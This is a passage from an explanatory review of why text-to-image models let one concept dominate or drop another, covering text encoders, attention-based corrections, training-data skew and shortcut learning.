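With all five words hidden, the model still drew the requested animals using only the special tokens. But the first-named animal no longer had an advantage, which doesn't fit well with Chen and colleagues' explanation. They argue that the earliest word builds up most because every later token absorbs some of it. If so, the end-of-text and padding tokens should also favour the cat, but they slightly favoured the dog.

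The last row fits their account better. Using a "dog" embedding with no "cat" in it narrowed the gap, so some of the first animal's advantage comes from mixing. But both animals then appeared together less often, and the cleaner embedding mainly changed which animal went missing.

Adding up the images in which each animal was distinctly visible gives about 65% for the first and 36% for the second, so this isn't quite dominance. If the model can draw nearly any of these animals alone, which Chen and colleagues didn't test, then pairing them makes both much less likely to appear, especially the second. Order may still strengthen dominance that has another cause. The castle comes first in "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", so it would be worth trying "a coaster with Neuschwanstein Castle on it", which puts the coaster first.

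CLIP shows a similar bias outside image generation. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, found that its text encoder favours the first-mentioned object and its image encoder favours larger ones. In an example from *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026), CLIP responded strongly to the motorcycle in a photo, treated the person as part of it, and barely responded to the word "person". Stable Diffusion doesn't use the image encoder to make a picture, so the image encoder's bias could affect the picture only through the text encoder, which learned to match the image embeddings.

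*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) put up to five copies of "This is a photo." in front of detailed captions. All the encoders it tested got worse at finding the right image, even though the captions were short enough to fit within the input limit. The encoders included Google's SigLIP, whose text encoder lets tokens attend in both directions, so one-directional attention can't be the only reason early words count for more.

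### Did newer encoders solve the problem?

Many later generators added or switched to T5, a Google language model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. That task depends on word order much more than matching captions to images does, and T5's encoder can use the words both before and after a given word to encode it. In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues speculated that T5 explained why Google's Imagen handled combinations better than its CLIP-based rivals.

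Scores have risen since then. *VSC* (Do, Nam and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Stable Diffusion on prompts with several objects, using an automatic score from 0 to 1.

| Version | Text encoder | Colour | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | CLIP | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2.1 | Larger CLIP | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 3.5 | Two CLIP encoders and T5 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The colour score rose by 0.13 without T5 and by another 0.26 with it. But version 3.5 also has a different image network, so the table doesn't show how much T5 contributed. A fair test would be to train the same image network on the same data with each encoder.

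The GenEval scores in the previous section suggest that T5 by itself isn't enough for good binding. FLUX.1-dev, which uses both T5 and CLIP, scored about twice as high on colour attribution as Stable Diffusion XL, which uses only CLIP, but well below Qwen-Image, whose encoder is a vision-language model. Vision-language models usually have one-directional attention, as CLIP does, so this kind of attention doesn't prevent good binding.

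Long prompts remain difficult. Do and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the attention correction of Rassin and colleagues, which encourages each attribute and its object to draw attention from the same region. The score fell from 0.81 for three attribute-object pairs to 0.57 for four and 0.18 for five. Even if the score is the product of the results for each pair, 0.81 for three pairs would imply about 0.70 for five, not 0.18. Do and colleagues' own method, which first makes a reference image of each pair, reached only 0.25.

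In these newer models it is also harder to say where encoding ends, because Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX update the text embeddings throughout denoising. *Padding Tone* found that padding which held almost no information at the start gained some during this process. With FLUX's word tokens blanked at every step and only the padding left, the images scored 0.22 for similarity to the prompt, against 0.33 normally and 0.10 for a blank prompt. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone produced a cosy-looking picture that otherwise matched the prompt poorly.

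### How much does the encoder explain?

The encoder accounts for fairly little of the missing-object problem in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Chen and colleagues compared several corrections on the same kind of two-animal prompt. Their own method optimises the text embeddings to make the animals more distinct. It reduced the first animal's advantage from 2.65:1 to 1.39:1, but the share of images showing both animals rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Attend-and-Excite raised that share to 34%, and Rassin and colleagues' correction raised it to 52%. Neither of these two methods changes the text embeddings, so the embeddings must already have contained enough information for the model to draw both animals far more often than it normally did.

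The encoder contributes more to wrong binding. Magnet's change to the noun embeddings alone raised the share of correct colours by 15 points, about twice the gain from Attend-and-Excite. But in Do and colleagues' tests, Rassin and colleagues' correction also raised the colour score of Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 0.37 to 0.63, without changing the embeddings. That correction gets its adjective-noun pairs from a grammatical analysis of the prompt, so it may be supplying a link that the embeddings express too weakly. The two kinds of correction overlap too much to show precisely how much of the error comes from the encoder and how much from the image network.

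## How does one concept win while the image is being formed?

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the winning concept usually gets the most attention at the first denoising step, and the losing concept's share falls soon afterwards. When a prompt names two ordinary objects and one goes missing, increasing the model's attention to the missing object often restores it. A milder version of this correction barely helped with prompts like "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", so attention may explain why concepts go missing in general better than it explains why one concept dominates another.

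### Choosing the DominanceBench prompts

Jeong and Lee took the candidates for DominanceBench from image captions in LAION. Each caption was 20 to 50 characters long and combined an artist, a fictional character or a landmark with a term from a list of mostly everyday objects, such as mugs and umbrellas. They generated ten images per caption with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept the caption if at least seven images had a DvD score above 36. The score is high when an image shows the first concept but not the second.

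Many of the resulting 300 prompts caused the same problem in other models. The average score stayed above the threshold for 85.33% of them in Stable Diffusion XL and 67.33% in PixArt, which uses a transformer as its image network.

DominanceBench can't show how common dominance is, because its filter kept only prompts that already showed the effect. An unfiltered set of 300 prompts, which Jeong and Lee built from the same lists of names and objects, gives a slightly better idea. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 92.67% of these prompts still averaged at least 36, so the filter made little difference for that version. On version 2.1, 50.67% did. But the lists contain names that Jeong and Lee expected to dominate, so these percentages apply to famous names on merchandise, not to prompts in general.

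### Attention at the first step

Stable Diffusion's image network shrinks the grid of the developing image in stages and then enlarges it again. Of its 16 cross-attention layers, layers 1 to 6 operate during the shrinking, layer 7 in the middle, and layers 8 to 16 during the enlarging. Layers 5 to 10 work at low resolution, where each grid cell covers a large part of the picture.

To measure how far one token monopolises a layer, Jeong and Lee average each token's attention weight over all image regions and heads (a layer runs several attention calculations side by side, and each is called a head). They then compute

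focus score = (a_max − a_others) / (H / log₂N + ε)

Here a_max is the largest weight and a_others is the mean of the remaining weights, so the numerator is the leading token's margin over the average of the others. N is the number of tokens, and H is the entropy of the weights, −Σ aᵢ log₂ aᵢ, which is zero if one token has all the attention and log₂N if every token has an equal share. Dividing H by log₂N scales it to between 0 and 1, so that prompts of different lengths can be compared. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

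With four tokens weighted 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the margin is 0.6, the scaled entropy is about 0.68, and the focus score is about 0.88. With weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the focus score falls to about 0.21.

At the first denoising step, DominanceBench prompts had higher focus scores in the low-resolution layers than "balanced" prompts, whose two concepts normally both appear. In layers 8 to 10, the dominant token received the most attention for 84.33% of the prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but for only 54.00% on version 2.1. The result on version 2.1 also depends heavily on which layers are measured. It was 72% for layer 10 alone but 26% for layers 5 and 6 together, where another word usually received the most attention.

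Jeong and Lee describe the attention as "sharply peaked", but the scores are small. When they tried to detect dominance from layers 9 and 10 of version 1.4, the best cutoff was 0.006, which 65% of DominanceBench prompts and 25% of balanced prompts exceeded. Since the scaled entropy is never more than 1, a score of 0.006 means a margin of 0.006 or less. (The margin may be small partly because a special token at the start of every prompt takes a large share of the attention, as Chefer and colleagues observed.)

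The comparison also confounds dominance with fame. DominanceBench prompts contain famous names, while balanced prompts describe common things, so a famous name might attract attention whether or not it displaces other concepts. Comparing good and bad images from the same prompt would separate the two effects.

### How the loser fades

A token can get plenty of attention early on and still be missing from the final image. For the prompt "The Colosseum Rome Italy Carry-all Pouch", the word "pouch" was the leading token in many regions of layer 7 at the first step. Those regions shrank quickly over the first ten of the 50 steps, and the final image had no pouch.

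Jeong and Lee looked for this pattern across DominanceBench. They subtracted the other tokens' mean weight from each concept's weight and tracked the result over time. The losing concept's weight fell from the start, while the winner's at first held steady or rose. However, they tracked the winner in layers 8 to 10 and the loser in layer 7, where each had peaked at the first step, so some of the difference could come from comparing different layers.

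We can't determine the direction of cause and effect from timing either. Attention to "pouch" may fall because the network is already drawing something else. Chefer and colleagues show a case where the model left out a frog, and the attention map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant parts of the picture.

### Switching off attention heads

One way to test whether part of a network causes an effect is to disable it. Jeong and Lee disabled one attention head at a time by multiplying its scores by 0.00001 before the softmax, which gives all tokens almost equal weight.

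They compared dominance with memorisation, in which a prompt makes the model reproduce a training image almost exactly. A dominance prompt counted as fixed if disabling just one head, in any layer, changed the image noticeably and brought the DvD score below 36. A memorised prompt counted as fixed if the image changed and no longer resembled the training image. Disabling one head fixed 77.6% of 500 memorised prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 45.3% of the DominanceBench prompts on the same version and 12.0% on version 2.1.

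The 45.3% may be too high. A prompt could enter DominanceBench with three of its ten images already at or below the threshold, and disabling a head changes the picture somewhat as a new random seed would. With so many heads to try, some fixes probably happened by chance, and the experiment has no random disturbance for comparison. The 12.0% could be too low. On version 2.1, 30% of the prompts averaged below 36 with no intervention, so the low figure may partly mean that disabling a single head rarely changes that model's pictures enough to count.

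Jeong and Lee also disabled random pairs and triplets of heads within a layer. This fixed more images for memorised prompts, but for dominance prompts it mostly damaged the images on version 1.4 and changed them little on version 2.1. They conclude that many heads contribute to dominance.

That fits the results, but so does a cause outside the cross-attention heads, such as the text embeddings or the layers that pass information between image regions. The heads in each pair or triplet also came from the same layer, so the tests could have missed a small group of heads spread over several layers. The successful single-head fixes were mostly in layers 1 to 6, while the dominant token's advantage was clearest in layers 8 to 10, so these later layers may just be receiving the imbalance from earlier ones.

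### Raising attention to a neglected object

A second kind of test changes the attention and leaves the rest of the model alone. Attend-and-Excite, the method of Chefer and colleagues, adds these operations to each of the first 25 of 50 denoising steps:

1. Run the network on the current noisy image and average its 16 × 16 attention maps, which gives one map per token.
2. Drop the start token and rescale the rest with a softmax.
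3. Smooth the map of each requested object, so that one stray cell can't pass for an object, and find its peak.
4. Compute the loss L = max(1 − peak) over the objects. Only the most neglected object affects it.
5. Change the noisy image z to z − α∇L, where α sets the size of the change, and then denoise as usual.

If the bowl in "a yellow bowl and a blue cat" has a peak of 0.9 and the cat has a peak of 0.2, the loss is 0.8, and the update raises the cat's peak. One update is often too small, so at three points in the process the method repeats it until every object's peak reaches a threshold. The threshold is 0.05 at the first point, 0.5 at the second and 0.8 at the third.

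Chefer and colleagues asked 65 people which of four sets of images, each made by a different method, best matched each prompt. For pairs of animals, Attend-and-Excite received 91% of the votes and plain Stable Diffusion received 2%. People were only comparing the four sets, so even the images they chose may not have matched the prompt.

Rassin and colleagues change the image in the same way but use a different loss. A grammar program first matches each adjective to its noun. The method scales every word's attention map to add up to one over the image, and measures the distance between two maps A and B as

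dist(A, B) = ½ Σ A log(A/B) + ½ Σ B log(B/A)

The loss adds the distances between adjectives and their own nouns and subtracts the average distance between those words and the rest of the prompt. For "a pink sunflower and a yellow flamingo", reducing the loss moves "pink" onto "sunflower" and moves both away from "yellow" and "flamingo".

Rassin and colleagues had human raters evaluate both methods on three sets of prompts. All the models in the table are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

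| Prompts | Method | Objects missing | Attributes on the right object | Attributes on a wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 21% | 59% | 69% |
| Simple | Attend-and-Excite | 1% | 82% | 64% |
| Simple | Rassin and colleagues | 3% | 95% | 24% |
| Several attributes per object | None | 26% | 48% | 30% |
| Several attributes per object | Attend-and-Excite | 11% | 52% | 32% |
| Several attributes per object | Rassin and colleagues | 16% | 75% | 19% |
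| Photo captions | None | 37% | 53% | 27% |
| Photo captions | Attend-and-Excite | 33% | 56% | 26% |
| Photo captions | Rassin and colleagues | 34% | 64% | 14% |

On the simple prompts, missing objects nearly disappeared without any change to the network's parameters, so the model could draw them all along. Attend-and-Excite left most of the misplaced colours where they were, so giving every object enough attention isn't enough for correct binding. And on ordinary photo captions neither method did much about missing objects. (Captions tend to mention more things, and Attend-and-Excite works on the weakest one at a time.)

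These results show that more attention can restore an object, but not that a lack of attention caused the omission. Both methods change the noisy image itself, which affects everything the network does afterwards. At the first step, this amounts to choosing better starting noise. In *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to that noise. They argue that some random noise suits a complex prompt badly, and that ordinary denoising has no mechanism for detecting and correcting a mistake once it has begun.

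### Too little attention, or too much overlap?

Rassin and colleagues found that objects were missing from images more often when they left out the part of their loss that pushes unrelated words apart. This suggests that objects interfere with each other, which a shortage of attention for one object wouldn't explain.

Marioriyad, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem*, compared three explanations on Stable Diffusion 1.4. An object might get too little attention in total, its attention might be spread too thinly over the picture, or its map might coincide with another object's. One of their four measures of overlap, for two maps P and Q that each add up to one, is

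overlap = Σ P × Q / (P + Q)

with the sum taken over all image regions. It is 0 if the maps have no region in common and 0.5 if they are identical. Across 190 prompts with two objects, the overlap measures correlated more strongly with success than total attention or spread did.

Following Attend-and-Excite, they then used each measure as a loss. The best one pushes the centres of the two attention maps apart.

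| Method | Both of two objects present (automatic judge) | All of three objects present (automatic judge) | Objects fully present (people, two-object prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 40.0% | 15.2% | 54.7% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 76.5% | 52.9% | 57.9% |
| Separating the centres | 88.2% | 73.6% | 70.2% |

Attend-and-Excite looks much worse in the last column than in the first. The human raters could also mark an object as partly present, worth half a point. With those half points included, Attend-and-Excite scored 69.6%, against 57.5% for the plain model. The scores with and without half points imply that partly formed objects rose from about 6% to 23%, while missing ones fell from about 40% to 19%. So Attend-and-Excite mostly turned missing objects into partly formed ones. Separating the centres left about 9% missing and 21% partly formed.

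Adding a total-attention term to the best loss raised the automatic score by only 0.8 points. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that overlap is the "root cause" of missing objects. Overlap does look like a better target for correction than total attention, but a missing object has no region of its own for its attention map to cover, so overlap could also be a result of the failure.

Overlap is also symmetric, so if the maps for the castle and the coaster coincide, overlap alone can't explain why the coaster is the one that vanishes. Some other difference between the two concepts must make one dominate. Moreover, a coaster with a castle printed on it requires both words to influence the same part of the picture. Marioriyad and colleagues report that a pizza stayed on its plate when they reduced overlap, so separating the maps need not separate the objects, but a picture printed on an object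 is a harder case.

### A small test on dominance prompts

In an appendix, Jeong and Lee rescaled the attention weights of the two concepts during the early steps, for all 300 DominanceBench prompts and three seeds on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The average DvD score was 80.08 with the weights unchanged. It fell to 77.29 when they raised the losing concept's weights, to 78.73 when they lowered the winning concept's weights, and to 74.76 when they did both.

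A drop of five points out of 80 shows that early attention has some influence, but the castle still dominates. The intervention was much weaker than Attend-and-Excite, which keeps adjusting the image until each object reaches a set level of attention, so the results don't prove that dominance is harder to correct by steering than ordinary neglect. A fairer comparison would run Attend-and-Excite and an overlap loss on the same 300 prompts and score the castle and the coaster separately.

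### When text and image share one sequence

In diffusion transformers, the image being formed can also influence the model's internal vectors for the prompt's words, so the vector for an object's name might indicate that the object is missing. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* tests this by collecting the vectors for object words while FLUX.1-dev generates two-object images, and training a linear classifier for each attention head to predict whether the object will appear.

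Classifiers reached 91% accuracy using the best head, but did little better than chance in the first layers, where the words have interacted little with the picture. The researchers also decoded the model's prediction of the finished picture at each step. In the early steps, the presence or absence of an object in that prediction matched the final image only 41% of the time, because most objects hadn't appeared yet. In the middle steps, it matched 96.5% of the time.

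They then subtracted the average vector for "present" from the average for "missing", and added the resulting direction to the vector for a requested object's word during the first 15 of 30 steps. This strengthened the signal that the object was missing, yet it made the model more likely to draw the object. On FLUX.1-dev, the success rate rose from 81% to 92% for two objects and from 18% to 40% for six. The reverse direction lowered these rates to 72% and 2%. Random directions gave 84% and 30%, so with six objects roughly half of the gain may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

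A more specific test used 100 images in which FLUX.1-dev had left out an object. When the researchers applied the change to the missing object's word, the object appeared in 70% of the new images. When they applied it to objects already in the picture, the missing one appeared in only 14%. This is good evidence that the signal is specific to the word, and it comes from a newer kind of model than the experiments above. Most of the benefit came from the first five steps, and intervening in those alone raised two-object success to 88%.

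The study, though, examines neglect with pairs of common objects, so it doesn't show whether a famous landmark suppresses the signal for a coaster. Its main results also don't show whether restoring one object damages another. Images made with the method sometimes contained extra copies of objects.

### When the model draws piece by piece

Unlike a diffusion model, an autoregressive image model can't revise what it has already generated. Janus-Pro, for example, produces 576 image tokens row by row from the top. *LOCUS* (Huang, 2026) measured when different features of the image become fixed.

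The method uses pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "a red car" and "a blue car". Huang copies the internal states from one run into the other over part of the sequence and checks whether the car changes colour. Copying states for the whole sequence changed the colour in all six pairs in an initial test. Copying states from a run that differed in size never changed it, and neither did copying only the first 11 tokens.

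The table shows how much of the sequence Huang had to copy, counting from the start, before half of the pairs changed. Huang measured only two features for Lumina-mGPT 2.0.

| Feature | Janus-Pro | LlamaGen-XL | Lumina-mGPT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 15% | 6% | 33% |
| Count | 8% | 31% | – |
| Size | 28% | 19% | – |
| Colour | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| Presence of an object | 38% | 75% | – |
| Material | 40% | 50% | – |

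Position comes before colour in all three models. The rest of the order is less certain, because Janus-Pro's figure for count comes from eight pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 61% of the sequence, and its figure for position comes from three. Colour changed most often when Huang copied rows in the upper middle of the picture and never when the copied rows were at the bottom, so the order doesn't depend only on when the model reaches the object's pixels.

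Huang used these results to decide which tokens to adjust when an image is wrong. On GenEval++, a set of 280 prompts with several requirements each, this raised Janus-Pro's accuracy from 24.6% to 46.8%. Adjusting the same number of late tokens gave 23.2%, so timing matters. Always adjusting the first tokens gave 43.6%, so choosing tokens to suit the feature added only 3.2 points. GPT-4.1 both guided the repairs and scored them, though a second judge ranked the methods in the same order.

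According to the late figures for presence, LlamaGen-XL could still gain a missing second object well into the sequence, whereas diffusion models seem to settle in the early steps which objects will appear. None of these pairs set one concept against another, so they don't measure dominance. One could measure it the same way, by copying states from a run for "a coaster" into a run for "a Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" at different points to find how late the coaster can still be made to appear.

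## Which patterns in the original training data make a concept dominant?

Lopsided combinations in the training data are the best-supported cause. A model that has mostly seen two things in one arrangement tends to draw that arrangement even when the prompt asks for another. How often a concept appears also matters, partly because it affects how early in training the model learns the concept. Most of the evidence comes from small models trained on simple pictures, and little of it tests dominance in the strict sense.

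### Frequency, combinations and variety

Suppose a model learns from 4,505 pictures of coloured shapes. The table gives an invented number of pictures for each combination.

| | Circle | Square | Triangle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Blue | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Green | 500 | 5 | 500 | 1,005 |
| Purple | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Blue, green and purple are about equally frequent in the training data, but they come with different shapes. No picture shows a blue triangle, so the model can only draw one by combining what it learned from other blue shapes and triangles of other colors. If it does this badly, nothing in training corrects it. Only five pictures show a green square. Training does correct mistakes on these, but they add so little to the average error that the model can fit the data well and still draw green squares badly.

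Purple is the worst case because every purple picture shows a triangle. The model can't learn from the data to separate the color from the shape, so a request for a purple circle may well produce a purple triangle.

The table doesn't show how varied the examples are. Its 500 red circles could be near-copies of one picture or differ in size, position and background. Researchers have fine-tuned models to test whether variety makes a concept dominant, which the next section covers.

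### How models learn to combine properties

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on pictures that each showed one of two shapes, in one of two colours and one of two sizes. Each picture came with a code for its properties instead of a caption, so a text encoder could not introduce mistakes. The training set contained four of the eight possible combinations.

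The models learned the unseen combinations in order of distance, which is the number of properties that differ from the nearest combination in the training set. For about ten epochs (passes through the training data), the colours were strongly biased towards red, the majority colour. Around epoch 20, the model could draw blue in combinations at distance one. The small blue triangle, at distance two, appeared quite suddenly around epoch 40.

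Okawa and colleagues explain the jump with a simple calculation. If a model has probability p of learning a given skill at each step, and a picture needs n skills, the chance of having them all after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and three skills, the chance of having any one skill after 20 steps is 64%, but the chance of having all three is only 26%. After 60 steps, these figures are 95% and 87%. The combined ability lags behind the individual skills, then catches up quickly. In the experiment, colour was the skill that delayed the small blue triangle.

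How often a combination appeared in the training data also mattered. The researchers varied the number of training pictures of one combination from 0 to 300. About ten large blue circles were enough for the model to learn colour quickly, but it learned shape only if the number of large red triangles passed a threshold. The model needed more of these pictures for unseen combinations than for those in the training set.

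In another training set, the code for "small" appeared only with triangles, much like purple in the invented grid. The model then drew small triangles when the code specified small circles, and fine-tuning did not fix this. The majority colour, by contrast, overrode the request only for a while.

### More pictures or more combinations?

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly on a grid of four shapes and eight colours. They trained models from scratch on 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images, and spread each total over 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 shape-colour combinations. For a given total, a model that saw more combinations saw fewer images of each.

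The models were consistently more accurate on combinations left out of training when they were trained on more combinations. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently help. When trained on 10,000 images of 24 combinations, the models drew all eight remaining combinations correctly.

The researchers then varied the number of shapes and colours, with about 15,000 images each time. When each shape appeared in two colours on average, about 40% of the images of unseen combinations were correct. With four colours per shape, the figure was between 59% and 100%, and with six or more it was always 100%.

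More combinations also helped with most other pairs of properties. The exception was shape and count, where only 10% of the images of unseen combinations had the right shapes even with the widest coverage. In most of these images the objects touched, and the scoring program treated touching objects as one, so the low figure may not mean that the model drew the wrong shapes.

Sethi and colleagues also asked for values outside the training range, such as a position closer to the edge than any in the training data. The table shows what percentage of the time one model got each of four properties right.

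| Request | Size | Position | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combination, all values in range | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Size out of range | 55 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Position out of range | 80 | 0 | 32 | 100 |

An unfamiliar position damaged the shape, but an unfamiliar size damaged neither the position nor the shape. This interference is one-sided, but it isn't dominance, because the unfamiliar position itself never appeared correctly.

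These models had about 22 million parameters, drew plain shapes on images of 64 × 64 pixels, and received numbers and labels instead of sentences. The figure of six colours per shape probably doesn't carry over to a large image generator. The general result, that a model needs training examples that combine each concept with a variety of others, is more likely to carry over because it doesn't specify a number.

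### Skewed positions

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied how models learn to arrange two objects. They measure the skew of a training set in two ways:

- Completeness of a position = the share of all concepts that appear in that position at least once
- Balance of a concept = the entropy of the positions it appears in, divided by the highest possible entropy

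If a mug is on the left in half of its pictures and on the right in the other half, its balance is 1. The balance drops to about 0.47 if the mug is on the left in 90% of them, and to 0 if it is always on the left. The score for a dataset is an average that gives more weight to more frequent concepts.

Both measures can be applied to positions in the picture (visual skew) or to grammatical roles in the caption (linguistic skew). "A mug left of a bowl" and "a bowl right of a mug" describe the same picture, but the mug is the subject of only the first.

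In the first experiment, the researchers trained models on pictures of two icons, one above the other, drawn from sets of 30 to 90 icons, and tested them on unseen pairs. With complete and balanced training data, the models drew every unseen pair correctly. With visually incomplete data, they never reached 100%, and with few icons their accuracy levelled off below 50%. Poor balance did less harm, and adding more icons partly made up for it. Linguistic skew mostly just slowed learning.

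The second experiment used photographs of 15 household objects, paired side by side. Each training set contained about half of the possible combinations. The table shows the results for visual skew as percentages.

| Completeness, first position | Completeness, second position | Balance | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 63 | 18.8 |
| 80 | 73 | 77 | 19.5 |
| 87 | 87 | 75 | 25.9 |
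| 100 | 100 | 73 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 88 | 28.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 48.6 |

Chang and colleagues describe the trend as consistent, but the fourth row doesn't fit it, because that training set was complete and still gave the worst result, well below the three incomplete sets. The sets with linguistic skew scored between 57% and 67%, better than the last row here, so the two series probably differ in more than skew. The results with photographs support the general idea less firmly than those with icons.

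The researchers found that 42% of the models' outputs showed the right two objects in the wrong order, and only 14% were fully correct. So the skewed data mostly led the models to show both objects in their usual arrangement instead of the requested one. The missing coaster is a different kind of failure, because one of the requested objects is absent.

Chang and colleagues also report that coverage, the share of possible combinations that appear in the training set, predicts accuracy poorly. The study of coloured shapes varied something different, which could explain why its result seems to contradict this one. Sethi and colleagues added combinations at random, so each shape came with more colours as coverage rose. In the icon experiments, a training set could cover many combinations and still never include a given icon on top. Both results make sense if seeing each concept in many different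 settings improves accuracy.

### A mouse chasing a cat

Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that an unusual scene is hardest to draw when its reverse is common. In their example pictures, a model asked for "mouse chasing cat" draws a cat chasing a mouse, but it draws "mouse chasing boy" correctly. They hypothesize that "cat chasing mouse" competes more strongly with the requested scene because it is far more common in the training data than "boy chasing mouse". Rarity alone would make both prompts hard, since mice rarely chase anything in photographs. The balance measure above can't explain the difference either, because it counts how often the mouse is the chaser but not what it chases.

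Their benchmark, RoleBench, has ten actions, such as riding, feeding and carrying, each with a common scene and its reverse. To score a picture, they use VQAScore, a vision-language model's estimate of how well an image matches a text. The directional bias is

β = match with the reversed prompt − match with the actual prompt

A positive β means the picture looks more like the reverse of the request. The table gives the scores for the unusual prompts as percentages.

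| Model | Match with the actual prompt | Match with the reversed prompt | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 79.7 | 23.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 56.4 | 73.6 | 17.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 59.5 | 80.4 | 20.9 |
| AuraFlow 2 | 74.6 | 84.7 | 10.1 |
| DALL-E 3 | 68.9 | 84.9 | 16.0 |

For the common scenes, β was between −34 and −24, so the models got those the right way round. Stable Diffusion XL scored almost the same whichever direction the prompt described. Its pictures scored 84.0 for matching the common description when the prompt described the common scene, and 79.7 when it described the reverse. For matching the unusual description, they scored 57.7 and 56.6, respectively.

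That is what you'd expect if the model ignores the direction, but a judge biased towards familiar descriptions would give similar numbers. This is a real worry because Chang and colleagues found that two vision-language models they tried as judges could not reliably recognise spatial relations.

Malakouti and Kovashka's remedy, ReBind, teaches the unusual scene in two halves. For "mouse chasing cat", a language model suggests scenes that keep the mouse as the chaser, such as "mouse chasing boy", and others that keep the cat as the target, such as "girl chasing cat". DALL-E 3 draws them, and the researchers discard pictures with a β of zero or more. They then fine-tune Stable Diffusion XL on the rest with

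loss = λ × (loss on the chaser scenes) + (loss on the target scenes)

where λ gradually rises to 5, because the chaser role is usually harder to learn.

This lowered β from 23.1 to 7.9. Nearly all of the change came from a weaker match with the reversed prompt, which fell from 79.7 to 65.8. The match with the actual prompt rose only from 56.6 to 57.9. By this measure, the new pictures looked less like a cat chasing a mouse but hardly more like a mouse chasing a cat. People still preferred ReBind's pictures, choosing them in 69% of comparisons with plain Stable Diffusion XL and choosing the plain model's in 22%.

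ReBind's remedy doesn't settle why the model fails, because adding many new pictures of mice chasing things should help whether the original problem was competition from the reverse scene or a shortage of chasing mice. Malakouti and Kovashka also trained a model on DALL-E 3's own attempts at both the common and the unusual scenes. That model did worse than ReBind, but many of its training pictures were wrong because DALL-E 3 often gets the direction wrong. A better comparison would use correct pictures of mice chasing cats. To test the hypothesis, you could count the captions for each scene and its reverse and check whether the ratio predicts which prompts fail.

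### Why the easier feature can crowd out the other

Skewed data help to explain which association a model learns, but two concepts can be equally informative and still not be equally easy to learn. Research on shortcut learning studies this in classifiers, networks that assign each input to a category. A shortcut is roughly a feature that works on the training data but fails elsewhere, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. (There is still no agreed formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out.)

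Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right category. Availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets with two features and made one of them more available by multiplying its signal. They then compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data:

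shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − best classifier's reliance on it

When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the available one. They could do so even when it was less accurate, for example when it was right 85% of the time but its signal was 64 times as strong. This bias was larger in deeper networks and very small in networks without any nonlinear step.

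The effect also appeared in images. Each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape gave a clue to the image's category. An image classifier, ResNet-18, relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour was the better clue.

The order of learning helps to explain this. Training changes a network in response to its errors. Once the easy feature gives the right answer for most examples, those examples produce little further error, so the network learns less from them about the harder feature.

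This argument applies quite directly to CLIP, which can often match a caption with its image using only one distinctive word. If that word is "Neuschwanstein", encoding "coaster" carefully does little to improve the match. The argument applies less well to the image network, which has to predict the noise in every part of the picture. If a training picture shows a coaster, drawing only the castle leaves an error that further training can still reduce. No one has shown that availability causes dominance in an image generator, but it is a plausible reason why one concept would dominate another.

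### A stereotype that overrode the prompt

In 2023, the social scientist Arsenii Alenichev and his colleagues tried to reverse a familiar image from charity campaigns, the white doctor who helps African children. They gave the image generator Midjourney 5.1 prompts such as "Black African doctor is helping poor and sick White children, photojournalism". According to the Ethox Centre, a bioethics centre at Oxford, that prompt produced a white doctor with Black children.

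*AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023), an NPR story, describes an experiment with Midjourney. The model did well when the prompt asked only for Black African doctors or only for white suffering children. When the prompt asked for both, the children were almost always Black, and the doctors were white in an estimated 22 of more than 350 images. Only one image in the experiment, from a prompt about traditional healers, showed a Black figure caring for a white child.

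This comes closer to a test of dominance than most of the benchmarks do, because each request was also tried alone. When the two requests were combined, almost no white children appeared, while about 94% of the doctors still had the requested skin colour. But Alenichev told NPR that he wasn't designing a rigorous study, and the story gives no counts for the separate prompts.

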